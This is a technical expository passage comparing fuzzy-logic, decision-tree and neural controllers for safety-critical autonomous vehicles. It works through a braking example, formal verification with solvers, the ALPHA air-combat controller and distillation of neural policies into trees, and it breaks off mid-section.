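# Rule-based and neural controllers for auditable safety-critical autonomy

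## What a controller is and what it means to audit one

A controller is the part of an autonomous machine that turns what the machine senses into actions. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off. Controllers in driverless cars, drones and aircraft handle more inputs, and people's lives depend on them. Some engineers build controllers from explicit rules that a person can read. Others train a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural networks have made robots far more capable, and how hard their controllers are to interpret and analyse. That difficulty matters to anyone who must approve such a machine or explain an accident.

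### States, actions and the loop

The state is the set of quantities that describe the machine and its surroundings at one moment, such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. An action is anything the controller can command, such as a steering angle or brake pressure. Mathematically, a controller is a function π that gives an action a for each state s, written a = π(s). Machine-learning researchers call this function a policy.

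The controller runs again and again, often many times a second. Each action changes the physical situation, and the changed situation supplies the next input. The controller and the physical system together form a closed loop. Researchers who feed inputs to the controller alone and examine its outputs, with no physics in between, are doing open-loop analysis. (Control engineers also use "open loop" for a device that ignores the results of its own actions, such as a heating timer. That is a separate meaning.)

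Judging a controller requires a statement of what it should do. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define a formal specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a system meets its specification. It starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be proved. The answer is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails. A "yes" holds only for the environment in the model, so if the model leaves out icy roads, the proof does not cover them.

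### A braking task

Suppose a vehicle travels in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle. The state is the gap d, from 0 to 100 m, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s (108 km/h). The action is a brake command u, from 0 to 1, which slows the vehicle at 8u m/s². Researchers use harder versions of this task as benchmarks. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), for example, the braking controller works from images instead of a measured gap.

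At full braking the vehicle needs v/8 seconds to stop. Its speed falls steadily from v to zero, so its average speed is v/2, and it covers (v/2) × (v/8) = v²/16 metres. Full braking therefore stops the vehicle in time only if

d ≥ v²/16.

The vehicle needs 6.25 m to stop at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s, and 56.25 m at 30 m/s. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the general condition, d ≥ v²/(2B), for a car that is closing on another car and can brake at up to B.

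*Safe AI* (2022) informally calls emergency braking safe if it prevents accidents in prescribed situations, at least up to some tolerable quantity. The inequality d ≥ v²/16 makes this exact by defining the prescribed situations as all the states that satisfy it. The specification is that a vehicle starting from any of these states never hits the obstacle. From any other state a collision is unavoidable, so it would be unfair to blame the controller.

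The formula is also optimistic. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) points out that safe braking also depends on reaction time, vehicle dynamics and road surface. A half-second delay at 30 m/s adds 15 m. A slippery road that halves the braking rate doubles the stopping distance to 112.5 m, more than the largest gap in the task.

### Families of controllers

A fuzzy controller consists of if-then rules such as "if the gap is short and the speed is high, brake hard". Each condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1. A gap of 35 m might count as short to degree 0.6 and as medium to degree 0.4. The controller blends the outputs of the matching rules, so the brake command changes gradually as the gap closes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats fuzzy rules as one of the main readable forms, along with logical rules and decision trees. The Namboku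 subway line in Sendai, Japan, has used fuzzy logic to control train speed since it opened in 1987.

A decision-tree controller chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. For example, it might test whether the gap is below 60 m and, if so, whether the speed is above 20 m/s. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a brake command. A tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 leaves, but any single action takes at most ten tests to explain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses maximum depth to limit the path an auditor must trace. The paper also notes that a tree with fixed leaves can command only a limited set of forces, so when it balances a pole on a cart, it cannot hold the pole perfectly upright, although the neural network can.

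Controllers can also be short programs. For the braking task, one line of code could compute the command as v²/(16(d − 2)), capped at 1, with full braking once the gap is 2 m or less. The formula gives the steady braking that stops the vehicle 2 m short of the obstacle. A user can step through a few conditions in such a program and trace the branch taken, as *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes for factory scheduling. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used language models to write Python functions for controlling a metal-rolling process, which an expert could inspect and adjust threshold by threshold. The best function contained a "conservative" branch that could never run, because an earlier line always returned first. A careful reader can find such a fault, but a single search produced dozens of candidates, each with a practically endless number of input combinations,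 so the researchers added an automated audit.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Teuber and colleagues trained a car-following network with four layers of 64 units. With two inputs and one output, such a network has about 12,700 adjustable numbers, none of which has a name or a physical unit. Networks can still be compact for what they do. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks replaced a rule table a thousand times larger.

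Most neural controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a reward, for example a small bonus for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision. The learning algorithm then runs the controller many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts its numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write the goal as finding the controller with the highest value of

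J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an expected value, that is, an average over possible runs. A controller that crashes once in a million runs can therefore score almost as well as one that never crashes.

The last family distills a network into rules. A strong controller acts as the teacher, and a simpler one, the student, learns to imitate it. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) first record the teacher's actions in the states it visits and fit the student to them. They then run the student, label the states it reaches with the actions the teacher would take there, and fit it again. The second step matters because the student's small mistakes lead it into states that the teacher never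 visits. Adding this step worked better than copying only the teacher's own runs on the classic control tasks and simulated robots they tested. The student is still a separate controller, so a proof about it does not carry over to the teacher.

### Verifiable, inspectable and good at the task

A controller is verifiable if someone can prove a stated property for every input in a stated range, not only for the inputs tested. It is inspectable if a trained person can follow how an input leads to an action and can predict the action for a new input. A controller can be verifiable, inspectable or good at its task and still lack one of the other qualities, though people often treat the three as one.

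Anyone can understand a controller that always commands full braking, and it takes one line to prove that it never causes a collision from a safe state. But the controller is useless because the vehicle never reaches its destination.

The car-following network of Teuber and colleagues shows that a controller can be verifiable without being readable. Their first analysis found unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. They trained it further, emphasizing the regions where it had failed, and then proved it safe for a trip of any length, except in a tiny region of very small gaps where a backup brake could take over. The proof took about two minutes of computing, but it does not help a person predict what the network will do at a given gap and speed.

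A controller can do well in testing and still have serious faults. The same researchers trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then showed potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. Testing had missed them because the dangerous gust sequences were so rare in the simulator's random wind.

Rules can fail in the same way. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled a decision tree for a toy version of the video game Pong. The tree scored perfectly, but verification found a case in which it lost the ball. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, and could then prove that the controller never loses.

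Writing a controller as rules does not guarantee that people can inspect it. Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from networks are often too large for people to understand reliably. Kohler and colleagues separate the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole controller. A deep tree can make each action easy to work out but still be hard to read as a whole, and a very small network may be easier to read. Researchers disagree about how well people can follow rules of realistic size.

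Smaller controllers tend to be easier both to read and to verify. When Kohler and colleagues used a verification tool to answer random yes-or-no questions about network behaviour, the tool took far less time on the smaller networks.

A controller is auditable if an outsider can check its behaviour before use and after an incident. To allow this, it must be sufficiently inspectable or verifiable and have adequate records. An investigator needs to know, for example, what the sensors reported and which version of the controller was running. Under this definition, a neural network that nobody can read can still qualify if it comes with a suitable proof, and a rule set can fail to qualify if it is too large to follow and nobody has proved anything about it. The US defence directive on autonomy in weapons also calls for auditable technology.

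### Checking one output and checking the whole approach

Suppose an auditor requires the braking controller to output a command of 1 whenever the gap is under 30 m and the vehicle is moving. This is an open-loop property, since it concerns one input and one output at a time. A controller passes this check for every possible input if it does nothing until the gap falls to 30 m and then brakes fully.

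Now suppose the vehicle starts 100 m away at 30 m/s, a safe state with more than 40 m to spare. It coasts for 70 m and begins to brake 30 m from the obstacle, but it needs 56.25 m to stop. Full braking over 30 m reduces the square of its speed by 2 × 8 × 30 = 480, from 900 to 420. The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 20.5 m/s, or 74 km/h, even though the controller satisfied the property throughout.

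Bak and Tran found the same gap in aviation. Researchers had checked the collision-avoidance networks against properties such as commanding a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, commands carried out instantly and an intruder that flies straight. They still found near-collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Random simulation was a poor substitute for this analysis, finding an average of 0.07 failures in 1.5 million encounters when the two aircraft were also closing vertically.

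A check on single outputs can still prove the whole approach safe if the property comes from the physics. Say the controller acts every 0.1 s. After one step the speed is v − 0.8u and the gap is d − 0.1v + 0.04u. The auditor can require that, from every safe state, the command leads to another safe state:

d − 0.1v + 0.04u ≥ (v − 0.8u)²/16.

At 30 m/s and a gap of 60 m, the controller may coast. At 58 m it must command at least about 0.42 of full braking, and at 56.25 m it must brake fully. If the controller meets this requirement in every safe state, each step from a safe state leads to another, so a vehicle that starts safe stays safe until it stops. The proof for the car-following network uses this kind of argument. It needs a trustworthy model of the vehicle and the right set of safe states, which is easy to find here but much harder to find for an aircraft in traffic.

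Seshia and colleagues recommend writing specifications for the whole system because it is hard to specify exactly what a component that recognises pedestrians should do with every image. It is straightforward to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves.

### What auditability might cost

Evidence is mixed on whether readable controllers perform worse. Kohler and colleagues distilled neural experts into roughly 40,000 small controllers, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The small controllers almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks, but performed worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. A controller for a simulated lunar lander could be simplified up to a point without losing performance. In the game Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, none of the small controllers reached the required score.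 The best compromise between simplicity and performance was a small network on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. Kohler and colleagues measured readability by computing time and file size, which are only proxies for the effort of a human reader.

Requiring proof may also limit what engineers can build. According to Manganaris and colleagues, one major group of methods, which computes every state a system can reach, has mostly succeeded on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

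When a controller performs worse, someone bears the loss. A braking controller with a few coarse rules may brake earlier and harder than necessary, which gives passengers a rougher ride and makes the manufacturer's car less attractive. In racing, worse performance means slower laps, and in air combat it could mean losing the aircraft. If a smoother controller that nobody can check fails in some rare state, the harm falls on the people in the vehicle's path, who had no say in which controller was used. Does a controller that outsiders can check have to perform worse, and if so, who should bear the loss?

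## Fuzzy logic controllers: how the rules compute, and what has been proved about them

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, and engineers have built controllers from them since the 1970s. The engineer writes rules using everyday words such as "near" and "fast", and the controller computes an exact command from them, always the same one for the same inputs. Because the calculation is exact, researchers can prove properties of the controller, and anyone with a calculator can find cases where rules that look sensible cause a crash.

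### From gap and speed to a brake command

In the braking task, the controller receives the gap d and the speed v. A membership function converts each of them into a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer chooses

near = (60 − d)/60 and fast = v/30,

replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. A gap of 60 m or more is then not near at all, and a gap of 30 m is near to degree 0.5. The opposite words take up the remainder: far = 1 − near and slow = 1 − fast.

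The designer then writes one rule for each combination of words, with a fixed brake command as its output. The controller multiplies the degrees to which a rule's two conditions hold to get the rule's firing strength. It then averages the outputs, weighted by firing strength. The calculation below is for a gap of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s.

| Rule | Output | Firing strength | Output × strength |
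|---|---|---|---|
| If near and fast | 1 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.333 | 0.333 |
| If near and slow | 0.4 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 0.067 |
| If far and fast | 0.4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.333 | 0.133 |
| If far and slow | 0 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 0 |

The last column adds up to a brake command of 0.53. The firing strengths always add up to 1 because the membership values for near and far add up to 1, and so do those for fast and slow.

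An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged, which proves that the command stays between 0 and 1 for every gap and speed. Many fuzzy controllers follow an older design by Ebrahim Mamdani, in which each rule outputs a fuzzy set, such as "brake gently". A final step, called defuzzification, converts the blend of these sets into one number.

### Readable rules that cause a crash

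With 30 m to stop from 20 m/s, the controller brakes too weakly, though most people would find nothing wrong with its four rules. It commands 0.53, but stopping in that distance under steady braking needs v²/(16d) = 400/480, or about 0.83.

The rules do not make up the difference by braking harder later. With 20 m left, the speed is still 17.6 m/s and the braking command has risen only to 0.58. At about 18.6 m, the vehicle leaves the set of safe states, and even full braking can no longer prevent a collision. It hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (39 km/h), although it started with 5 m to spare. Starting earlier does not help much. From 100 m away at 30 m/s, the same rules produce a collision at about 12 m/s.

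The controller brakes too weakly because it blends the rules' outputs. It commands full braking only when the gap is fully "near" and the speed fully "fast", which means a gap of zero at 30 m/s. As the vehicle approaches, the shrinking gap strengthens "near" and raises the command, but the falling speed weakens "fast" and holds the command down. Raising the output of the near-and-slow rule from 0.4 to 1 helps, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at nearly 4 m/s. Reading the rules does not reveal either failure, because both come from how the numbers combine over several seconds.

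### Too many rules

A controller with n inputs and k fuzzy sets for each input needs kⁿ rules to cover every combination. Two inputs with two sets each need four rules, while ten inputs with three sets each need 3¹⁰ = 59,049, more than a reviewer is likely to read.

A hierarchy avoids this growth. One small fuzzy system combines two inputs into an intermediate value, another combines that value with a third input, and so on. Ten inputs need nine such systems with nine rules each, for a total of 81 rules.

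The saving limits performance. Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch (2015), in *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control*, point out that a perfectly trained hierarchy cannot outperform a perfectly trained single system that connects every input to every output. If two inputs matter in combination but enter different branches, the hierarchy may lose the connection between them. But in practice, nobody can train the single system perfectly.

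Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, measured both effects on a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. Their hierarchy has 150 rules, while a single system with the same ten inputs would have 39 million. That version did not fit into 32 gigabytes of memory, so they cut it to 4.2 million rules and gave it the same amount of training. It performed far worse than the hierarchy. They also merged the three systems that control a tank's gun into one, which raised the number of rules from 75 to 625. This version performed slightly better than the original, but they kept the original because it was easier to explain and verify. They trained each version only once, so the size of the performance loss they accepted is uncertain.

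The hierarchy may also become harder to understand. A reader knows what a gap in metres means, but may not know what an intermediate value of 0.7 means. The StarCraft hierarchy gives its intermediate values sensible names, such as "shot safety", which combines the damage a shot would do to friendly units with the health of the weakest of them. But if a training algorithm adjusts the whole hierarchy to improve the final result, it may turn "shot safety" into some other quantity that the name no longer describes.

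Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, measured what is lost by preventing this. Their system estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails. It does not control the engine, but it has the same structure as a fuzzy controller. They require an intermediate value to have a meaning fixed before training, its own training target, and protection from later training. They also require evidence that the sensors can detect the quantity it represents. They therefore trained the lowest systems in the tree to estimate the health of engine parts such as compressors and turbines, froze them, and then tuned the upper levels to predict remaining life.

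Letting the training for remaining life also change the damage values reduced the typical error from 8.07 flights to 6.78. In an engine-by-engine comparison, the difference was 2.14 flights, with a plausible range of 1.13 to 3.34. However, a mechanic can no longer treat the compressor's damage value as a measure of damage to the compressor.

### Tuning the rules by evolution

Writing 150 good rules and placing the fuzzy sets by hand is difficult, so a genetic algorithm searches for both. It creates a population of candidate controllers, scores each one in simulation, and breeds the next generation by mixing and slightly altering the better ones. A genetic fuzzy tree is a hierarchy of fuzzy systems tuned together in this way.

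Each controller is encoded as a string of digits so that the algorithm can mix it with others. A system with two inputs and three fuzzy sets per input has nine rules, which fit into a three-by-three table. If its four possible outputs are numbered 0 to 3, reading the table row by row gives a string such as 012123133, and changing one digit changes one rule. For a tree, the string has a separate section for each small system, and the algorithm mixes each section only with the corresponding sections of other strings.

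Ernest and colleagues used the method to control a simulated squadron of unmanned combat aircraft that flies a fixed route through air defences. For each incoming missile, the controller chooses between a rechargeable laser and a limited stock of defensive missiles. Its eight fuzzy systems fit into a string of 448 digits, whereas a single system would have needed about 6.6 × 10¹⁴. Completing a mission earned 100 points, and losing an aircraft subtracted 40 and ended the mission.

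The designers still set the obvious rules by hand, such as using the laser when no missiles remain. They also noticed that the squadron was being shot down because it saved ammunition even when the mission was almost over and one threat remained, so they added a small system that compares the remaining time with the known threats and chooses between "cowardly", "normal" and "brave" behaviour. Because the structure was readable, they could name the missing consideration and add it. They describe the finished controllers as easy for operators to understand, but only a test with operators could show that.

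### ALPHA

The best-known genetic fuzzy tree is ALPHA, which controls groups of fighter aircraft in simulated air combat. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes its design. Psibernetix, a small company in Ohio, began developing ALPHA with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. The immediate purpose was to give pilots a better simulated enemy to train against.

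ALPHA receives more than 150 inputs, including positions, speeds, estimated missile ranges and the number of shots the enemy has fired. Separate branches of the tree handle tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and "defensiveness", a measure from 0 to 100% of how threatened an aircraft is. In the defensiveness branch, one fuzzy system combines distance and altitudes into an effective range, and a second combines that range with the threat's direction and turning rate. ALPHA uses known solutions and common-sense rules where fuzzy systems are unnecessary. The whole program could update its plans for four aircraft about 154 times a second on one core of an ordinary processor.

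Candidates trained first against the laboratory's existing controller and later against fixed versions of ALPHA. The score counted kills and continually subtracted each aircraft's defensiveness, so a controller that won after several narrow escapes scored lower than one that won without coming under serious threat.

In the published mission, ALPHA controls four red aircraft against two blue ones. These aircraft all fly equally well, but blue has longer-range missiles and a radar aircraft with coverage in every direction. In one example, a red aircraft fires a missile that blue can easily evade, but evading it forces blue to turn in a particular direction. A second red aircraft on the other side then fires at blue's escape route.

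Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and former instructor in enemy tactics, took manual control of the blue aircraft. He easily beat the laboratory's older controller, but in repeated attempts against the mature version of ALPHA he scored no kills, and the red aircraft shot him down every time. These trials are encouraging but not independent, because Lee helped develop ALPHA's tactics and is an author of the paper. The paper does not report the number of attempts and leaves formal results to later publications.

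According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Nick Ernest, the head of Psibernetix, told a London conference that twelve fighter pilots had flown with and against ALPHA in a later series. The researchers limited ALPHA's aircraft to gentle turns of 1.9 g, weak acceleration and a top speed 200 knots below that of the humans' aircraft. ALPHA still won numerous engagements, both when it had four aircraft against two and when each side had two, so greater numbers cannot explain all of its wins. Ernest warned the audience, "This is not reality".

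Twelve pilots are too few to show that a controller is reliable, although they can show that it is a serious opponent. Even if all twelve had lost and were a random sample of fighter pilots, as many as 22% of pilots might still be able to win, at the usual 95% confidence level. The reported "numerous wins" are weaker evidence than that. Repeated fights against the same person add little, because that person may have a weakness that other pilots don't share. A simulator also tests a controller only against the sensor failures, weapons and aircraft behaviour that its programmers included. The trials provide even less evidence of how ALPHA would compare with the neural networks that have since learned air combat.

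Ernest and Cohen also present ALPHA as suitable for proof and explain how software can translate its fuzzy systems into formal logic and check them, but they don't list any properties proved of ALPHA itself. *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a Research Outreach article made with the team's approval, mentions formal verification of certain safety-critical aspects without naming them. Researchers have proved specific properties of other fuzzy controllers.

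### Turning rules into equations

The braking controller shows why proof is possible. Replacing the words with their formulas and simplifying gives, for any gap up to 60 m,

u = 0.4 − d/150 + v/50 − dv/9000,

and for larger gaps u = v/75. The four rules are therefore two short polynomials, each valid in its own region. Engineers call such a function piecewise polynomial.

An auditor can give these formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. For braking, the auditor asks for a safe state that becomes unsafe a tenth of a second later. If the solver can show that no such state exists, the controller never takes the vehicle from a safe state to an unsafe one, whatever the gap and speed. Here such a state does exist. At a gap of 25 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the vehicle needs full braking, but the formula gives 0.58. A tenth of a second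 later, the vehicle needs 23.9 m to stop and has only 23.0 m.

Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach* (2017), applied this method to a controller that keeps a pendulum upright. To make the conversion exact, they used triangular fuzzy sets that each end where their neighbours peak, multiplied degrees for "and", and took a weighted average as the output. With seven sets for each of two inputs, the controller becomes 36 polynomials of the same form as the one for braking.

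The researchers used Z3, a solver from Microsoft, to check whether the controller ever pushes the pendulum the wrong way when it is off-centre and moving further away. Z3 proved that this cannot happen in any of the 36 regions. They then deliberately added a bad rule, and Z3 found the region it affected.

Proving that the pendulum stays near upright was harder. The standard method, due to Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find an energy-like quantity that is zero when the pendulum stands still and upright, is positive otherwise, and never increases. The researchers chose a candidate and tested it at many points in simulation, where it never increased. Z3 then found states in eight regions where it increased. The controller may still be stable, since another quantity might have worked, and 5,000 further simulations in those regions showed no sign of instability. A simple linear controller failed the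 same test with its own candidate, so the difficulty was not unique to fuzzy logic.

### Proofs about drones

The same group then worked on collision avoidance between drones. In *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) used ordinary if-then logic to choose whether a drone passes in front of or behind another, and small fuzzy controllers to set its turn rate. They used a solver to prove that the fuzzy controllers always turn the drone in the intended direction.

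This proof is short enough to do by hand. Let h be the other drone's heading relative to one's own, as a fraction of a full circle. Let g be the gap and c the closing speed, each as a fraction of its maximum. For passing in front of a drone that crosses from right to left, where h lies between 0 and 0.5, their polynomial can be rearranged as

turn rate = [1 + c(1 − g)(1 − 4h)]/2,

with positive values meaning left. The factor c(1 − g) lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − 4h is greater than −1. The bracket is therefore always positive, and the drone always turns left.

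The proof covers only the direction of the turn, so the turn may still be too weak to avoid a collision. The formula shows that when the other drone approaches almost head-on, with h = 0.49 and g = 0.4, the turn rate falls from 0.5 at near-zero closing speed to about 0.21 at the highest closing speed. The controller therefore turns more weakly in the more urgent case. This weakness evidently appeared in the collision-avoidance system, where the output was multiplied by 1.58 because it was too weak to prevent some collisions, especially head-on ones. In tests with the intruder starting straight ahead, two fixed-wing drones still came within 60.8 m of each other, where anything below 60 m counted as a collision.

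A checker found a mistake in the decision logic. Two drones flying towards each other with a tiny sideways offset could choose opposite turns and steer into each other's path, because a range of angles left out one of its end points. Random simulation would be unlikely to hit such a case exactly. After the correction, the checker proved that two drones that can see each other always choose compatible actions.

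Two collisions still occurred in 25,116 simulated flight hours when the researchers switched off the system that plans wider separation. Two drones flying side by side would turn away from each other, as the proof guaranteed, which put each outside the other's field of view. Neither had any memory of the other, so both turned back toward their routes and toward each other. The cycle repeated until they came too close. The proved components worked correctly, but the proof did not cover the closed loop of sensors, navigation and movement over time. With the separation-planning system switched on, a shorter simulation of 9,277 hours had no collisions.

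*Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation* (Arnett, Ernest and colleagues, 2020) examines a drone controller whose rules came from evolutionary training. The drone flies along a virtual corridor, measures the distance to the walls with five sensors, and collects targets. According to Research Outreach, the controller had to meet four requirements. It must not command more than the drone can do at its minimum or maximum speed, or start a turn without enough room. It must turn away from a side wall less than 50 m away, and fly level when the drone is already in the middle of a straight stretch.

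The trained controller flew the corridor successfully in many scenarios, but it violated several of these requirements, and the team left the repairs to later research. The result is still useful to an auditor because the solver identified which requirements always hold and which do not. The result also shows that a fuzzy tree can be readable and perform well in simulation but still break rules its designers consider essential.

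### Finding and repairing faults in StarCraft II

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips carried the process through to repair. All three worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the software they used. Their controller plays a game in which it commands six marines, a medical aircraft and a siege tank against sixteen fast-moving aliens called zerglings. When the game's built-in controllers play both sides, the human ground forces die and at least seven zerglings survive on average. The tank is powerful, but its shells also damage friendly units near the target.

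Training took about 9,000 simulated battles. Because luck affects each battle, every candidate fought three times and received the worst of its three scores. The best candidate won with four of the six marines alive. The researchers then checked it against four specifications, which they had to convert from words into numbers. For example, they took "very high" health to mean more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

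One specification required the medical aircraft to give a marine a healing priority below 0.25 if the marine's health was very high and nobody was attacking it. The checker found a violation at full health and no damage, where the priority was 0.3. The researchers traced the fault to a single rule, a precision rarely possible with neural networks, and changed the priority that the rule gave such marines from "low" to "very low".

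The controller already met the specification for the marines' fire, which requires that if another marine has chosen a nearly dead target, the priority for shooting at it must be very low. Nobody had written this requirement into the training, so the proof confirmed behavior the controller had learned by itself.

When a shot would hit a friendly unit in poor health, the tank should fire only if the shot would do very high damage to the enemy. The checker found that the tank violated this specification in a case with moderate damage, where the firing priority was 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.5. Three connected fuzzy systems produce that number, so the researchers could have repaired it in several ways. They lowered the outputs of the shot-safety system, which kept that system's meaning intact, and then proved that the specification held. In a small test battle, the repaired controller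 lost one marine instead of two.

The last specification was stricter and prohibited any shot that would damage a friendly unit. The trained controller violated this too, so the researchers adjusted it by hand until the checker proved compliance. In the demonstration battle, the tank then held its fire while zerglings surrounded a marine, and its side lost. The proof was sound, but the requirement was bad for the mission. The researchers note that a real safety authority might still prefer such a rule, and give speed limits as an example. Someone would still have to decide that preventing damage to friendly units is worth losing battles.

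These proofs cover only the controller's choices. They do not model how units move or how much damage an attack does, so they cannot guarantee that any marine survives. They resemble a proof about the brake command in the braking task, rather than one about stopping in time.

The study's software also gives simple explanations. For each input, it reports the fuzzy set with the highest degree, as in "Bid output is Very High because target health is Very Low". This works well when one rule dominates. In the braking example at 30 m and 20 m/s, however, "near" and "far" tie at 0.5, and the two strongest rules give outputs of 1 and 0.4. Naming only one of those rules would misrepresent the command of 0.53. The researchers stress that fuzzy logic makes explainable systems possible but does not guarantee them.

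### What larger fuzzy trees make possible

The engine-life estimator of Henry and colleagues shows how far the structure could extend. Its tree has 411 rules, whereas a single fuzzy system over the same 13 sensor readings would need 1,594,323. The estimator keeps no memory between flights, its membership functions are made of straight lines, and its rules have constant outputs, so a solver could handle it as an exact piecewise polynomial.

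The researchers list properties that someone could now try to prove: the estimates stay within their limits, more damage never increases the estimated remaining life, and complete failure of any part reduces that estimate to zero. The design makes these properties hold under stated conditions, but the researchers ran no solver, so the properties have not yet been formally proved.

Even a complete proof would apply only to the estimated damage, not the actual damage in the engine. A system could correctly reduce remaining life whenever estimated damage rises and still miss a fault that its sensors cannot detect. The researchers tested all 286 three-sensor combinations and found none that reliably identified fan wear. When they excluded engines with isolated fan faults from training and then tested on them, the typical error was 19.6 flights, compared with an average of 12.2 across fault types,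 and the estimates tended to overstate remaining life.

### No direct contest with neural controllers

None of these studies compares a fuzzy tree with a modern neural controller on the same task. ALPHA fought an older controller, versions of itself and people. The StarCraft study compared its tree only with other fuzzy systems and left other learning methods to future work. Arnett and Cook's fuzzy pendulum controller settled faster than a linear one, but a linear controller is much easier to beat than a modern neural one.

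Henry and colleagues come closest, comparing a fuzzy tree with published results from neural networks that estimate engine life. In the most similar test, a small network with 10,631 adjustable parameters had a typical error of 8.2 flights, while the fuzzy tree, with 333, had an error of 11.5. The comparison is loose because nobody reran the network under the same conditions. The fuzzy tree's designers also capped the remaining life it had to predict, which lowers its measured error. These results suggest that the tree is less accurate but much smaller and easier to read. However, the task was estimation, and nobody has yet measured the size of any such gap in control.

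## Decision trees distilled from neural networks

The output of a decision-tree controller is easier to calculate by hand than that of a fuzzy controller, because a tree never blends rules. Good trees are hard to find by trial and error. Some researchers train them without a teacher network, but it is more common to train a neural network first and then distill it into a tree.

### One action per box

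Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one state variable with a fixed number. The tests therefore divide the state space into boxes, and the controller takes the same action throughout each box.

The smallest useful tree for the braking task has one test. It brakes fully if the gap is below 57 m and otherwise coasts. If the controller reacts instantly, this is safe at every speed up to 30 m/s, because a vehicle at that speed needs 56.25 m to stop and a slower one needs less. If the controller acts only every 0.1 s, the vehicle can travel up to 3 m between decisions, so the threshold must rise to about 60 m. But the tree brakes slower vehicles much earlier than necessary. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s could stop in 6.25 m, so the 57 m threshold makes it stop about 51 m from the obstacle.

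Letting the tree test speed reduces the waste. A tree with three speed bands could brake at distances below 7 m for speeds up to 10 m/s, below 26 m for speeds up to 20 m/s, and below 57 m for higher speeds. Its thresholds form a staircase above the stopping-distance curve d = v²/16, and more bands bring the staircase closer to the curve. The table assumes bands of equal width, each with its threshold at the exact stopping distance for the band's top speed.

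| Speed bands | Leaves | Largest distance by which the tree brakes too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 m |
| 3 | 6 | 31 m |
| 6 | 12 | 17 m |
| 30 | 60 | 3.7 m |

Better performance therefore requires more leaves. The ride is also jerky. With the three-band tree, a vehicle arriving at 25 m/s brakes fully at 57 m, slows to 20 m/s with 43 m left, coasts until the gap is 26 m, and then brakes fully again. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* measures this kind of switching by counting how often a pole-balancing tree reverses its push.

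A test that combines two quantities can replace many steps of the staircase. The rule "brake fully if d is below 1.9v" applies the brakes when the obstacle is less than 1.9 seconds away at the current speed. It is safe up to 30 m/s and never brakes more than 14.4 m too early, so this two-leaf tree does better than a twelve-leaf tree with ordinary tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a distillation method that uses such slanted tests, and reports that the resulting trees matched their teachers and that people could edit them. However, slanted tests produce regions that are not boxes, and the fastest ways of verifying trees depend on boxes.

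### Why copying the teacher's runs fails

A tree fitted only to recordings of the teacher's own runs can go wrong quickly. Suppose the teacher always slows the vehicle to 15 m/s by the time the gap is 30 m, but the tree brakes slightly late and reaches that gap at 20 m/s. No recording contains a vehicle moving that fast at that gap, so the tree has no test that separates the two speeds. It commands about 0.47 of full braking, which suits 15 m/s, but the vehicle needs 0.83, so the next state is even further from anything in the recordings.

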